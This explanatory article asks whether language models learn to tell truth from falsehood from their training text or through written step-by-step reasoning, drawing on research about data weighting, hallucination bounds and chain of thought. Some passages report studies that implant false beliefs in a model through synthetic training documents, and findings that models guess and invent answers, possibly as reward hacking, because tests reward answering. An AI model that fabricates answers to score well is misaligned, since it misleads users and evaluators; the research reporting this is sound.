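# Telling truth from falsehood in language models: training data and step-by-step reasoning

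## The dispute and the terms it uses

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train them on trillions of words from web pages, academic papers, program code and other sources, which mix fact, fiction, opinion and error. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a model can learn from this material to tell true statements from false ones. Some hold that it cannot, and that it can get at the truth only by reasoning in text it writes before answering. Others hold that learning to predict text already teaches a model much of the distinction, and that written reasoning inherits the errors in the training text. Truth discrimination, the ability in dispute, means giving true statements a different response, score or internal state from false ones.

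### One question answered in two ways

NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* explains that the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. Many people think summer is warmer than winter because the Earth is closer to the Sun then, but the Earth comes closest in January, during the northern winter.

A direct answer is one that a model gives without writing any reasoning first. Asked why there are seasons, a model might give the popular answer, "because the Earth is closer to the Sun". A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. For the same question, a model might reason that if distance caused the seasons, the whole Earth would have summer at the same time. But Australia has summer while Canada has winter, an objection that the University of Rochester's *The Seasons* also raises. So the cause must affect the two hemispheres in opposite ways, as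 the Earth's tilt does by turning one towards the Sun and the other away. Both answers are invented examples, and a direct answer could just as well name the tilt, since many textbooks do.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and gave them to people and to a series of OpenAI models. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. A late version of GPT-3 immediately answered "30 days". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the doubling out as an equation and reached the right answer, 59 days.

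Across all the puzzles, GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people. When the researchers told it to use algebra, that share fell to 29%. But correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, while other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%, so the written reasoning stopped the model from giving the tempting answer more often than it led to the right one. ChatGPT-4 got 95% right when free to reason in writing, and still got 88% right when told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation.

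The bat puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. The reasoning about the seasons works only if the model correctly recalls that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, which it can only have learned from its training text.

### Prediction, weights and prompt space

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training it reads a document and assigns, at each position, a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss:

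loss at position *t* = −log p(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, it is 4.61. The standard training procedure, as *OptiSelect* (2026) defines it, minimises the average loss over the corpus by drawing batches of text uniformly at random and adjusting the model slightly after each one. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true. If the model gives "tilt" a high probability and the next word in the text is "distance", the loss is high even though "tilt" was correct.

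The adjustments change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its forecasts and hold what it learned in training. Prompt space is the text the model can read while it answers, including what the user supplied and what the model has written so far. Hagendorff and colleagues compare it to a notepad. The model rereads the whole text before each new token, so it can use results it has already written down.

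It matters whether a claim is in a model's prompt or in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the prompt of a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They also trained 25 versions of the model, each on 10,000 synthetic documents that treated one false fact as true. When the ordinary model went along with a fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. The versions with a false fact in their weights asserted it as their own knowledge.

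Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. A base model has had only pretraining. Post-training then uses examples, human ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers. A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training through rewards), to write a long chain of thought before answering. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document these stages in *Olmo 3* for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They made Olmo 3 Think, which reasons in writing, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without written reasoning, from the same base.

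In practice the stages overlap. The Olmo team pretrained its base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, about 8% of which was synthetic reasoning traces. A current "base model" may therefore have been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, and experimenters who use one to learn what raw text teaches have to allow for that.

### The pessimistic argument

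The case against learning truth from prediction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training corpus mixes true statements with false ones.
2. Nothing in the corpus labels which statements are true.
3. The training loss counts every word alike, in true sentences and in false ones.
4. Therefore the model learns what people say, and not what is true.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that patterns in text don't reflect which statements are true. If true statements tend to appear in different contexts from false ones, a program that predicts text could learn the difference without labels for which are true. Much of the dispute is about how far that happens.

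The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2025), in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, bases his version of the argument on contradiction. If a corpus contains both the statement that the Earth is round and the statement that it is flat, a statistical model of that corpus will produce one or the other, depending on the prompt. Brette argues that choosing better books does not help, because science is a debate in which rival theories coexist, so no scientific corpus is consistent either. He also argues that a larger model does not help, because it still models the contradictions. He adds that the result will not sound uncertain, because "if you merge two confident propositions, you get a confident contradiction, not doubt".

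Brette is right that a good model of such a corpus must be able to produce both sides. A model that could not continue a flat-Earth pamphlet in character would predict that text badly. But to continue pamphlets with a flat Earth and textbooks with a round one, the model has to distinguish the two kinds of source, and that distinction may carry information about truth. His argument shows that the model's output will be inconsistent, but it does not show that the model cannot tell truth from falsehood. In a companion post, Brette also denies that a statistical model of an inconsistent internet could ever reason consistently. Anyone who accepts his premises should expect a chain of thought to contain the same contradictions as a direct answer.

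Optimists reply that the training data is less jumbled than the premises suggest. Fiction and fact usually differ in style and presentation. Log files, research papers and industry reports mostly record things that happened, and learning how the world works helps a model predict them. This is a good reply about fiction but a weaker one about sincere error, because a web page that attributes summer to the Earth's distance from the sun can look just like one that attributes it to the tilt of the Earth's axis.

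In *Language Without Propositions*, the philosopher Jakub Mácha (2026) separates two problems that the pessimistic argument tends to merge. The truth source problem is that models do not receive true statements reliably marked as true. Old text about Pluto, for example, more often calls it the ninth planet than a dwarf planet. The truth representation problem is that models, in Mácha's view, have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, because models work with tokens and truth belongs to whole statements. He regards the problems as independent. A model trained only on true statements might still fail to represent them as true, and being able to represent truth would be of little use if the model never received any.

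Mácha thinks that the representation problem explains most hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements that a model produces whether or not anyone wrote them before. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) supports part of this by proving that the pretraining objective leads to errors even when the corpus has none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof does not settle whether models represent truth. A model could distinguish true from false quite well for facts that appear often in its training data and still have to guess at a birthday that appears once. Whether models lack the representation that Mácha describes is an empirical question, and looking inside them is a better test than counting their mistakes.

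The premise about labels is also weaker than it seems. NASA's page on the seasons states the popular belief and then calls it incorrect, and encyclopedias, textbooks and fact-checking sites do the same for thousands of other beliefs. These corrections are labels of a kind, but they are also just more text, and a conspiracy site can call the truth a lie just as firmly. Some researchers have tried adding information from outside the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments in which models were trained on text from artificial grammars with metadata placed in front of it. The average prediction loss hardly changed, and the effect on other measures depended on the length of the prompt. Such metadata describes where a text comes from, so even where it helps, the model still has to learn which sources are reliable.

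### How developers weight the text

Taken literally, the premise that every word counts alike is correct. *VCORE* (2025), which proposes a different weighting, describes the usual uniform average as "implicitly treating each token as equally informative and equally reliable". Uniform weights are the default because they give an unbiased estimate of the slope of the loss over the whole body of text, and training follows that slope.

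But developers decide which text the average runs over. If a document appears in the training data *w* times, its loss counts *w* times, so the quantity that training reduces is really

total loss = Σ *w*(*d*) × loss(*d*), summed over all documents *d*

and a developer sets *w*(*d*) to zero by leaving the document out. The Olmo 3 report shows how much room this gives. The team started from 252.6 billion web documents. Filters against spam, adult content, repetitive text and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion, and the removal of duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. The second cut bears directly on popular falsehoods. A false claim that a thousand sites copy word for word ends up counting about once, while one that a thousand people put in their own words still counts a thousand times.

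The team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality, and repeated the best tiers. In one example the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times. The other sources also received very different treatment, as the figures from Ettinger and colleagues show:

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the training mix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
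| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A word on a mathematics page counted, on average, about eight times as much as a word on a general web page. This weighting follows truth only loosely. The program that scored web pages for quality learned to distinguish ordinary web text from chat and instruction data and from ELI5, a set of simple explanations from an internet forum. It therefore measures how much a page resembles a helpful explanation, and a fluent page that wrongly explains summer by the Earth's distance from the sun might well score highly. Wikipedia, which many readers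 would pick as the most dependable source in the table, makes up 0.04% of the mix and received roughly average weight.

Correctness does influence the training data in one way. To choose the proportions of topics and sources, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted the reference answers to benchmark tasks. The team preferred mixtures that made those answers more probable. This favours subjects and sources that help with correct answers, but it cannot favour a true sentence over a false one within the same group of pages. The third premise therefore holds for individual statements but not for sources. This weakens the pessimistic argument, because a model trained more heavily on careful sources will reproduce more of what careful people say, though on this evidence it is still reproducing what people say.

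### An intermediate view

The AI researcher Owain Evans (2024), in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, takes a position between the two camps. He suspects that a model giving a direct answer has usually not weighed any evidence and instead draws on human testimony. By this he means answers in its training documents that fit the context and resemble the sources that led to truthful answers in post-training. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. GPT-3.5's immediate answer was that the theorem is not false, and Evans is confident that the model had not checked the proof. Most people who can state the theorem have not checked the proof either. Any justification the model gives afterwards did not cause its answer.

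Evans thinks reasoning is more likely to determine what a model concludes when it comes before the answer. He thinks a model that answers directly is still doing more than repeating what people have said, because it combines many people's answers in something like a vote weighted by source. It can do better than most of the individuals it learned from, but it does badly where nearly all the human answers are bad.

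Evans calls these "quick takes" and reports no new experiments. He concedes that models sometimes do not follow the reasoning they write, and that written reasoning brought only modest gains on many tasks. He also lists three ways a model might evaluate a claim without written reasoning. It might have something like an expert's trained intuition. It might carry out a few steps internally, such as comparing two birth years to say whether Eisenhower was older than Orwell. GPT-4 struggled with this when the years were close. Or it might have derived the answer during training, while compressing related facts. Evans considers this last possibility unlikely for complex scientific questions.

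He was writing in March 2024 about GPT-4 and Claude 3, and he expected the balance to shift. Developers can train a model on the results of its own written reasoning, so that it can quickly judge what once took a page of steps. ChatGPT-4's 88% score when it answered the puzzles without explanation is consistent with that idea but does not confirm it. Hagendorff and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy when answering the doubling puzzles directly rose from 12% to 92% after seven solved examples in the prompt. A model can solve those puzzles by subtracting one from the total, and it can learn that trick without evaluating anything.

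### Three questions in one

People who argue about whether models "know what is true" may be asking whether a model represents truth, says what is true, or can find out what is true. Mácha's thesis is about what models represent, Brette's evidence is about what they say, and Evans is mostly interested in what they can find out. A result on one question does not settle the others, and much of the disagreement comes from treating it as if it did.

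A model can give a false answer even when it has the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37% in one version of the test. Many of the errors came from models that had answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. In a simpler case the team describes, many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because walking is the usual recommendation in text about short distances. Those models very likely had the information that a car must be at the car wash to be washed.

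A model's answers can also change while its general ability stays the same. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the Olmo 3 base models saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each copy correctly labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The models switched back and forth between labelling claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks remained steady. On a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, the smaller model mostly gave the popular wrong answer, and the larger one alternated between the wrong answer and the right one. A false answer from one copy is therefore weak evidence that the model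 has not learned a better one.

Finding out is different because it concerns claims whose truth is not already stored in the model's weights. How far written reasoning can go depends on the claim. It can solve the bat-colony puzzle from the prompt alone, and it can work out the cause of the seasons from one or two remembered facts, if the model recalls them correctly. However long the chain of thought, it cannot recover a stranger's birthday that the weights do not contain. The model would need to look that up in a record. A record is one kind of verifier, which is anything outside the model's own text that checks an answer, such as a proof checker, a test or an observation.

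## What predicting mixed text can teach about truth

A model that predicts both flat-Earth pamphlets and textbooks well has to tell them apart. It can do this from vocabulary, layout, spelling and the other claims on the page. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer properties of a passage's likely writer, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences influence the text it produces.

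### Telling sources apart

Suppose a corpus contains many answers to each of a set of yes-or-no questions. Reliable sources wrote 40% of the text, and they give the true answer 90% of the time. Unreliable sources wrote the other 60% and give the true answer only 30% of the time, as people might when a popular myth is easier to believe than the truth. A model that ignores the source can do no better than match the overall proportions:

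P(true answer) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

If the style of a page makes it 95% likely that a reliable source wrote it, the chance that the page gives the true answer is much higher:

P(true answer) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

A style that points just as strongly to an unreliable source lowers the figure to 0.33. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability that the source is reliable from 40% to 95% takes evidence that is 28.5 times as common in reliable sources as in unreliable ones. Three subtle, independent clues would be enough if each were about three times as common in reliable sources. Identifying the source also lowers the training loss. On these questions, the average loss is 0.69 for a model that ignores the source and 0.50 for one that always identifies it.

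The example proves that context can separate sources of different reliability without labels, but it does not show how a model could learn which sources are reliable. Suppose the reliable pages look like textbooks, the others look like forum posts, and the true answer to one question is yes. In the corpus, textbook pages give that answer 90% of the time and forum pages 30% of the time. The same text could come from a world where the answer is no, textbooks are right 10% of the time, and forums are right 70% of the time. A model trained on that text would make the same predictions in either world. The figure of 87% is a forecast of the answer a certain kind of page will give, and it becomes information about the truth only if something else shows that such pages are reliable.

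Other parts of the corpus may show which sources are reliable. Some pages correct others, and some record measurements or events that a reliable source's claims help to predict. Agreement is another clue, because correct answers match while independent mistakes tend to differ. In the example, two reliable pages give the same answer 82% of the time and two unreliable pages 58% of the time. But a close-knit group of believers could agree 95% of the time and would then look more reliable than the textbooks by this measure. Post-training can also identify the better sources if human raters reward answers in their style.

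Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested when a model can apply what it has learned about a source's truthfulness on one subject to another subject. They suggest that models separate truth from falsehood by recognising a truthful "persona", meaning a group of sources that share recognisable features. They trained small models on arithmetic equations written by invented agents, with each equation beginning with its agent's name. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction.

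In one version of the data, two agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and a third used the false meanings. In the other, each of the three agents was truthful about a different pair of operators. The researchers then added agents whose equations covered only three of the four operators and checked which meaning the model would give them for the fourth. In the first version, which contained consistently truthful agents, the model gave the true meaning to a new agent that had been truthful so far. In the second, the model gave the most truthful new agent the false meaning, because the original agent most similar to that new agent was wrong about the fourth operator.

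Both versions contained the true meaning of every operator, but the model generalised only from the one in which truthful agents resembled each other. Reliable sources therefore have to have something in common besides being right. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that naming the agent in every equation made the task easier than reading real text, where a model must infer the author. They also made true and false answers equally hard to compute, so their results don't show whether truth has an advantage when it is the simpler pattern. Experiments have to measure how strongly models trained on mixed data prefer correct answers.

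Their work on a larger model, Alpaca, is suggestive but less clear. They trained it on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58% by human judgement. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. This fits the idea that Alpaca could already recognise truthful sources and only needed training to imitate them. But the team points out that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have partly learned to answer "no" more often. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

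### Documents as voters

A corpus usually has many documents that bear on a question, and a model can combine them. Evans, whose intermediate view compares a direct answer to a vote, describes the mechanism in a deliberately simplified form. The model has stored its training documents, and each one votes for the answer it contains, with a weight that depends on how closely the text leading up to that answer resembles the question:

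support for answer *a* = Σ similarity(*d*, question), summed over documents *d* that answer *a*

Post-training then adjusts the weights. Evans points out that the picture is incomplete, since models can also solve simple arithmetic problems that don't appear in any document.

A majority vote among documents can be more accurate than the documents themselves. A well-trained predictor reproduces proportions, so if 54% of the relevant documents give the true answer, it will write the true answer 54% of the time. If its developers set it to write only the most probable answer, which is the one the majority of documents give, it will write the true answer every time.

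The Condorcet jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, gives the size of the gain. It concerns an odd number of independent voters choosing between two answers, each with the same chance *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For 101 sources that are each right 55% of the time, the chance that at least 51 of them are right is

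Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101−*k*), for *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.84

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sources from 101. With 1,001 such sources the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. The theorem works just as strongly in the other direction. If each of the 101 sources is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

The documents' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If all 101 documents copy a single original, the majority is right only as often as that original, 55% of the time. If they copy five independent originals about equally often, the majority is right 59% of the time. Removing duplicates from the training text, as the Olmo team did, therefore makes the majority more likely to be right.

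Shared misconceptions damage a majority vote more than copying does. Suppose sources are right 65% of the time on three quarters of all questions, and 25% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a myth misleads most people. The average source is still right 55% of the time, but a majority of 101 sources is right on only about 75% of questions, and adding more sources will never raise its accuracy above that. On the myth questions, the majority is almost never right, while a single source is right 25% of the time. The belief that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons is probably an error of this kind, since many people reach it from the same everyday experience of standing near a fire. A false answer that a model gives because people often write it is called an imitative falsehood.

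A model that has learned which sources to trust can answer correctly even where most of its training text is wrong. Suppose that 11 of the 101 documents come from independent sources that are right 90% of the time, and the other 90 come from sources that are right 30% of the time. A majority vote of all 101 is almost always wrong, but a majority vote of only the 11 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

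Hu and colleagues cite research indicating that a false continuation can also become more probable than the correct one when the correct fact is rare or when writers express it inconsistently. Different wordings of a true answer divide its probability among them, so a myth that always appears in the same phrase can be more probable than any one of them.

### Errors from error-free text

Source inference and voting concern false statements that people wrote. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the proof from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model will make errors even after training on error-free text. The proof relates producing statements to judging them.

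They divide all the plausible statements in some domain into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. The generative error rate, err, is the probability that a statement the model produces belongs to *E*. For the judging task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", half of the examples come from the training text, where everything is valid, and half are random picks from *E*. The language model itself acts as the judge. It classes a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of examples that it puts in the wrong class, then for any model

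err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mixture. A false statement that the model rates above the threshold makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging task, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. Suppose the valid statements that the model rates below the threshold make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the judging task. A calibrated model will produce low-rated statements about 10% of the time, and because so few low-rated statements are valid, nearly all of those it produces will be errors.

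A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, measured by δ, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to close this gap because, if it were large, simply scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would reduce the loss.

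For example, suppose the training text gives no clue to a person's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes every date as an error. This is correct for all the dates except the true one, so the misclassification rate is one half. Here δ is zero, and if the model cannot abstain, the bound on the generative error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

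The bound has three conditions:

- The training text must be free of errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when it is not.
- The model must be close to calibrated, as base models often are. Post-training can move a model away from calibration, and a model that never made errors of this kind would have to be poorly calibrated.
- There must be many more wrong answers than valid ones. A true-or-false question has one of each, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 1 and the bound says nothing. A separate theorem for multiple-choice questions without abstention gives a minimum error rate of 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the best misclassification rate that a given type of model can reach, where *C* is the number of choices. With two choices, the factor of two disappears.

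Errors in the training data are therefore only one cause of false answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues treat copied errors as an additional cause and do not include them in the proof. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The theorem can also support the optimists. Read in reverse, it implies that a calibrated model that rarely produces errors must be good at separating valid statements from invalid ones by the probabilities it gives them. This is a form of telling truth from falsehood that the model learns from prediction alone. But the judging task uses random errors, and most random errors about the seasons would be easier to reject than the popular one, so a model could do well on the task and still fail to separate the truth from a widespread myth.

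### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also work out how often a base model will face questions it can't answer. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. They define the singleton rate as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

The rule that links this rate to errors goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a corpus are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about a fifth of further mentions will probably concern people whose birthdays have not come up before. The number of facts that appear once therefore indicates how many are missing. A model could memorise every fact that appears once and still get the missing ones wrong.

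The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and a calibrated model, this gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. With only one million examples, the correction for sample size alone is nearly 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

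The rule explains, for example, why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. But it does not explain why models often invent references to books and articles, even though real publications usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models represent the facts poorly. They explain mistakes in counting letters the same way, since models receive text as tokens rather than letters. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly answered one.

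In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of the theorem on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, such as which actor appeared in which film, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements rose more slowly because the models also became less calibrated, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the minimum rate of false statements.

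Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them reduced false statements by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations tested on fine-tuned language models. This complicates the case for removing duplicates. Removal stops a copied falsehood from getting extra weight, but it also increases the share of true facts that the model sees only once.

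These results depend on a particular definition of truth. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) point out that in the original framework, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. If that source were a conspiracy forum, its conspiracy theories would count as facts. They also show that calibration is not essential. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, however large its corpus.

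The proof assumes that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for most of what a physics student learns, because a few principles make some unseen statements much more likely than others. For example, a model that has read about the tilt of the Earth's axis can work out that Chile has summer in January even if no page mentions it. The theorem sets a limit on guessing arbitrary facts, but it doesn't settle how much a model can infer about facts that follow a pattern.

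### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models often guess when they lack a fact, instead of saying so, because of how developers test them. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper reviews ten widely used tests and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its scoring guide suggests that an "I don't know" could still score below an answer that is fair but contains invented facts.

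Developers use such scores to choose between models, which can lead them to choose a worse one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors.

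The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model with a probability *p* of being right should answer only when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, that is, when *p* > *t*

A deduction of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a deduction of three points above 75%.

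To see how scoring affects the choice of method, they tried a simple way of reducing errors on four models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the average scores when the questions did not mention the scoring:

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with check | Score with one-point deduction, one answer | Score with one-point deduction, with check |
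|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when each error lost a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions did state a deduction of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. These were reasoning models, and written reasoning had not stopped them from guessing too often.

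*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from tests to the rewards used in post-training. If the reward favours long and confident answers over accurate ones, training makes the model more likely to invent detailed answers.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, must always produce a continuation and has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact. In their view, better incentives can teach a model to write "I don't know" but not when to write it. Their evidence is an external checker from their earlier work, which compares each answer with a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers. This shows how useful an external checker is, but not that a model without one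 cannot abstain sensibly.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it has some internal signal of which questions it can answer. When it was free to decline, it was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it answered nearly every question, but the share of all questions it got right rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its earlier answers stayed roughly the same, only about one in ten of the additional answers was correct, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

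It is harder to tell how many of the false answers in everyday use come from test scoring. The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, and developers who select for high scores plausibly end up with models that guess. But *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, without separating the two by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind from memory, but the honest response differs, so the comparison can help separate a lack of knowledge from a learned habit of answering anyway.

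## What written reasoning can and cannot establish

Working out a fact that appears in no document takes computation, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each new token. Writing out its reasoning lets the model do more before it answers. It also puts facts learned from separate documents into one text, where the model can combine them or notice that they conflict. But written reasoning cannot supply information that is missing from both the weights and the prompt.

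### More steps of computation

A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. One pass through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. If every step of a calculation needs the previous result, a calculation with enough steps will not fit in one pass. But the next pass also reads the token just produced, so the model can write down an intermediate result and continue the calculation from there.

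Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this adds for an input of *n* tokens:

| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need a working memory of about log *n* bits |
| About *n* | Among other things, the behaviour of any finite-state machine |
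| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in the class P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. A finite-state machine moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, like a turnstile that locks and unlocks. P contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, *n*. The claim that *n* reasoning steps are more powerful than none assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which nobody had proved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. Their proofs also use slightly idealised transformers, and show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

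In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved similarly that *T* written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Deciding whether a sum is odd or even splits into parts that a model can do in parallel, and one layer was enough without any written steps. The other three tasks, which were combining a series of permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit, don't seem to split up this way. Models that used a chain of thought needed only a few layers for these tasks, while the others needed many or failed.

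*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra tokens help simply by giving the model more time, whatever they contain. The task amounts to following an object through a series of rotations and naming which of 60 orientations it ends in. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, for up to 128 rotations. With filler in place of the orientations, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to write down only some of the orientations also did no better than guessing.

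Without a chain of written steps, models with two, four and eight layers kept track of about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively. More layers therefore let a model handle longer problems without writing, but only up to a limit. Training may also fail to teach a model what it could do in a single pass. On a related task that a single pass can solve in theory, four-layer models without a chain got only a quarter of the long problems right.

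### Facts learned in separate documents

The talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2023) uses modus ponens, the rule that derives "B" from "A implies B" and "A", to contrast reasoning in the prompt with reasoning from memory. GPT-4 applies the rule easily when both premises are in the prompt. The task is different when each premise is in a separate training document and the model must immediately say whether B is true. It then has to retrieve both premises from its weights and combine them within a single forward pass, unless it already combined them during training.

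Evans's group tried this with invented chatbots. One document said that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. A model that had combined the two facts would answer in German when asked for Latent AI's response to a question about the weather. Models failed completely until the researchers added 300 paraphrases of the facts. After that, they answered questions that needed one fact nearly as well as when the fact was in the prompt. They did much worse on questions that needed two facts, though still better than chance.

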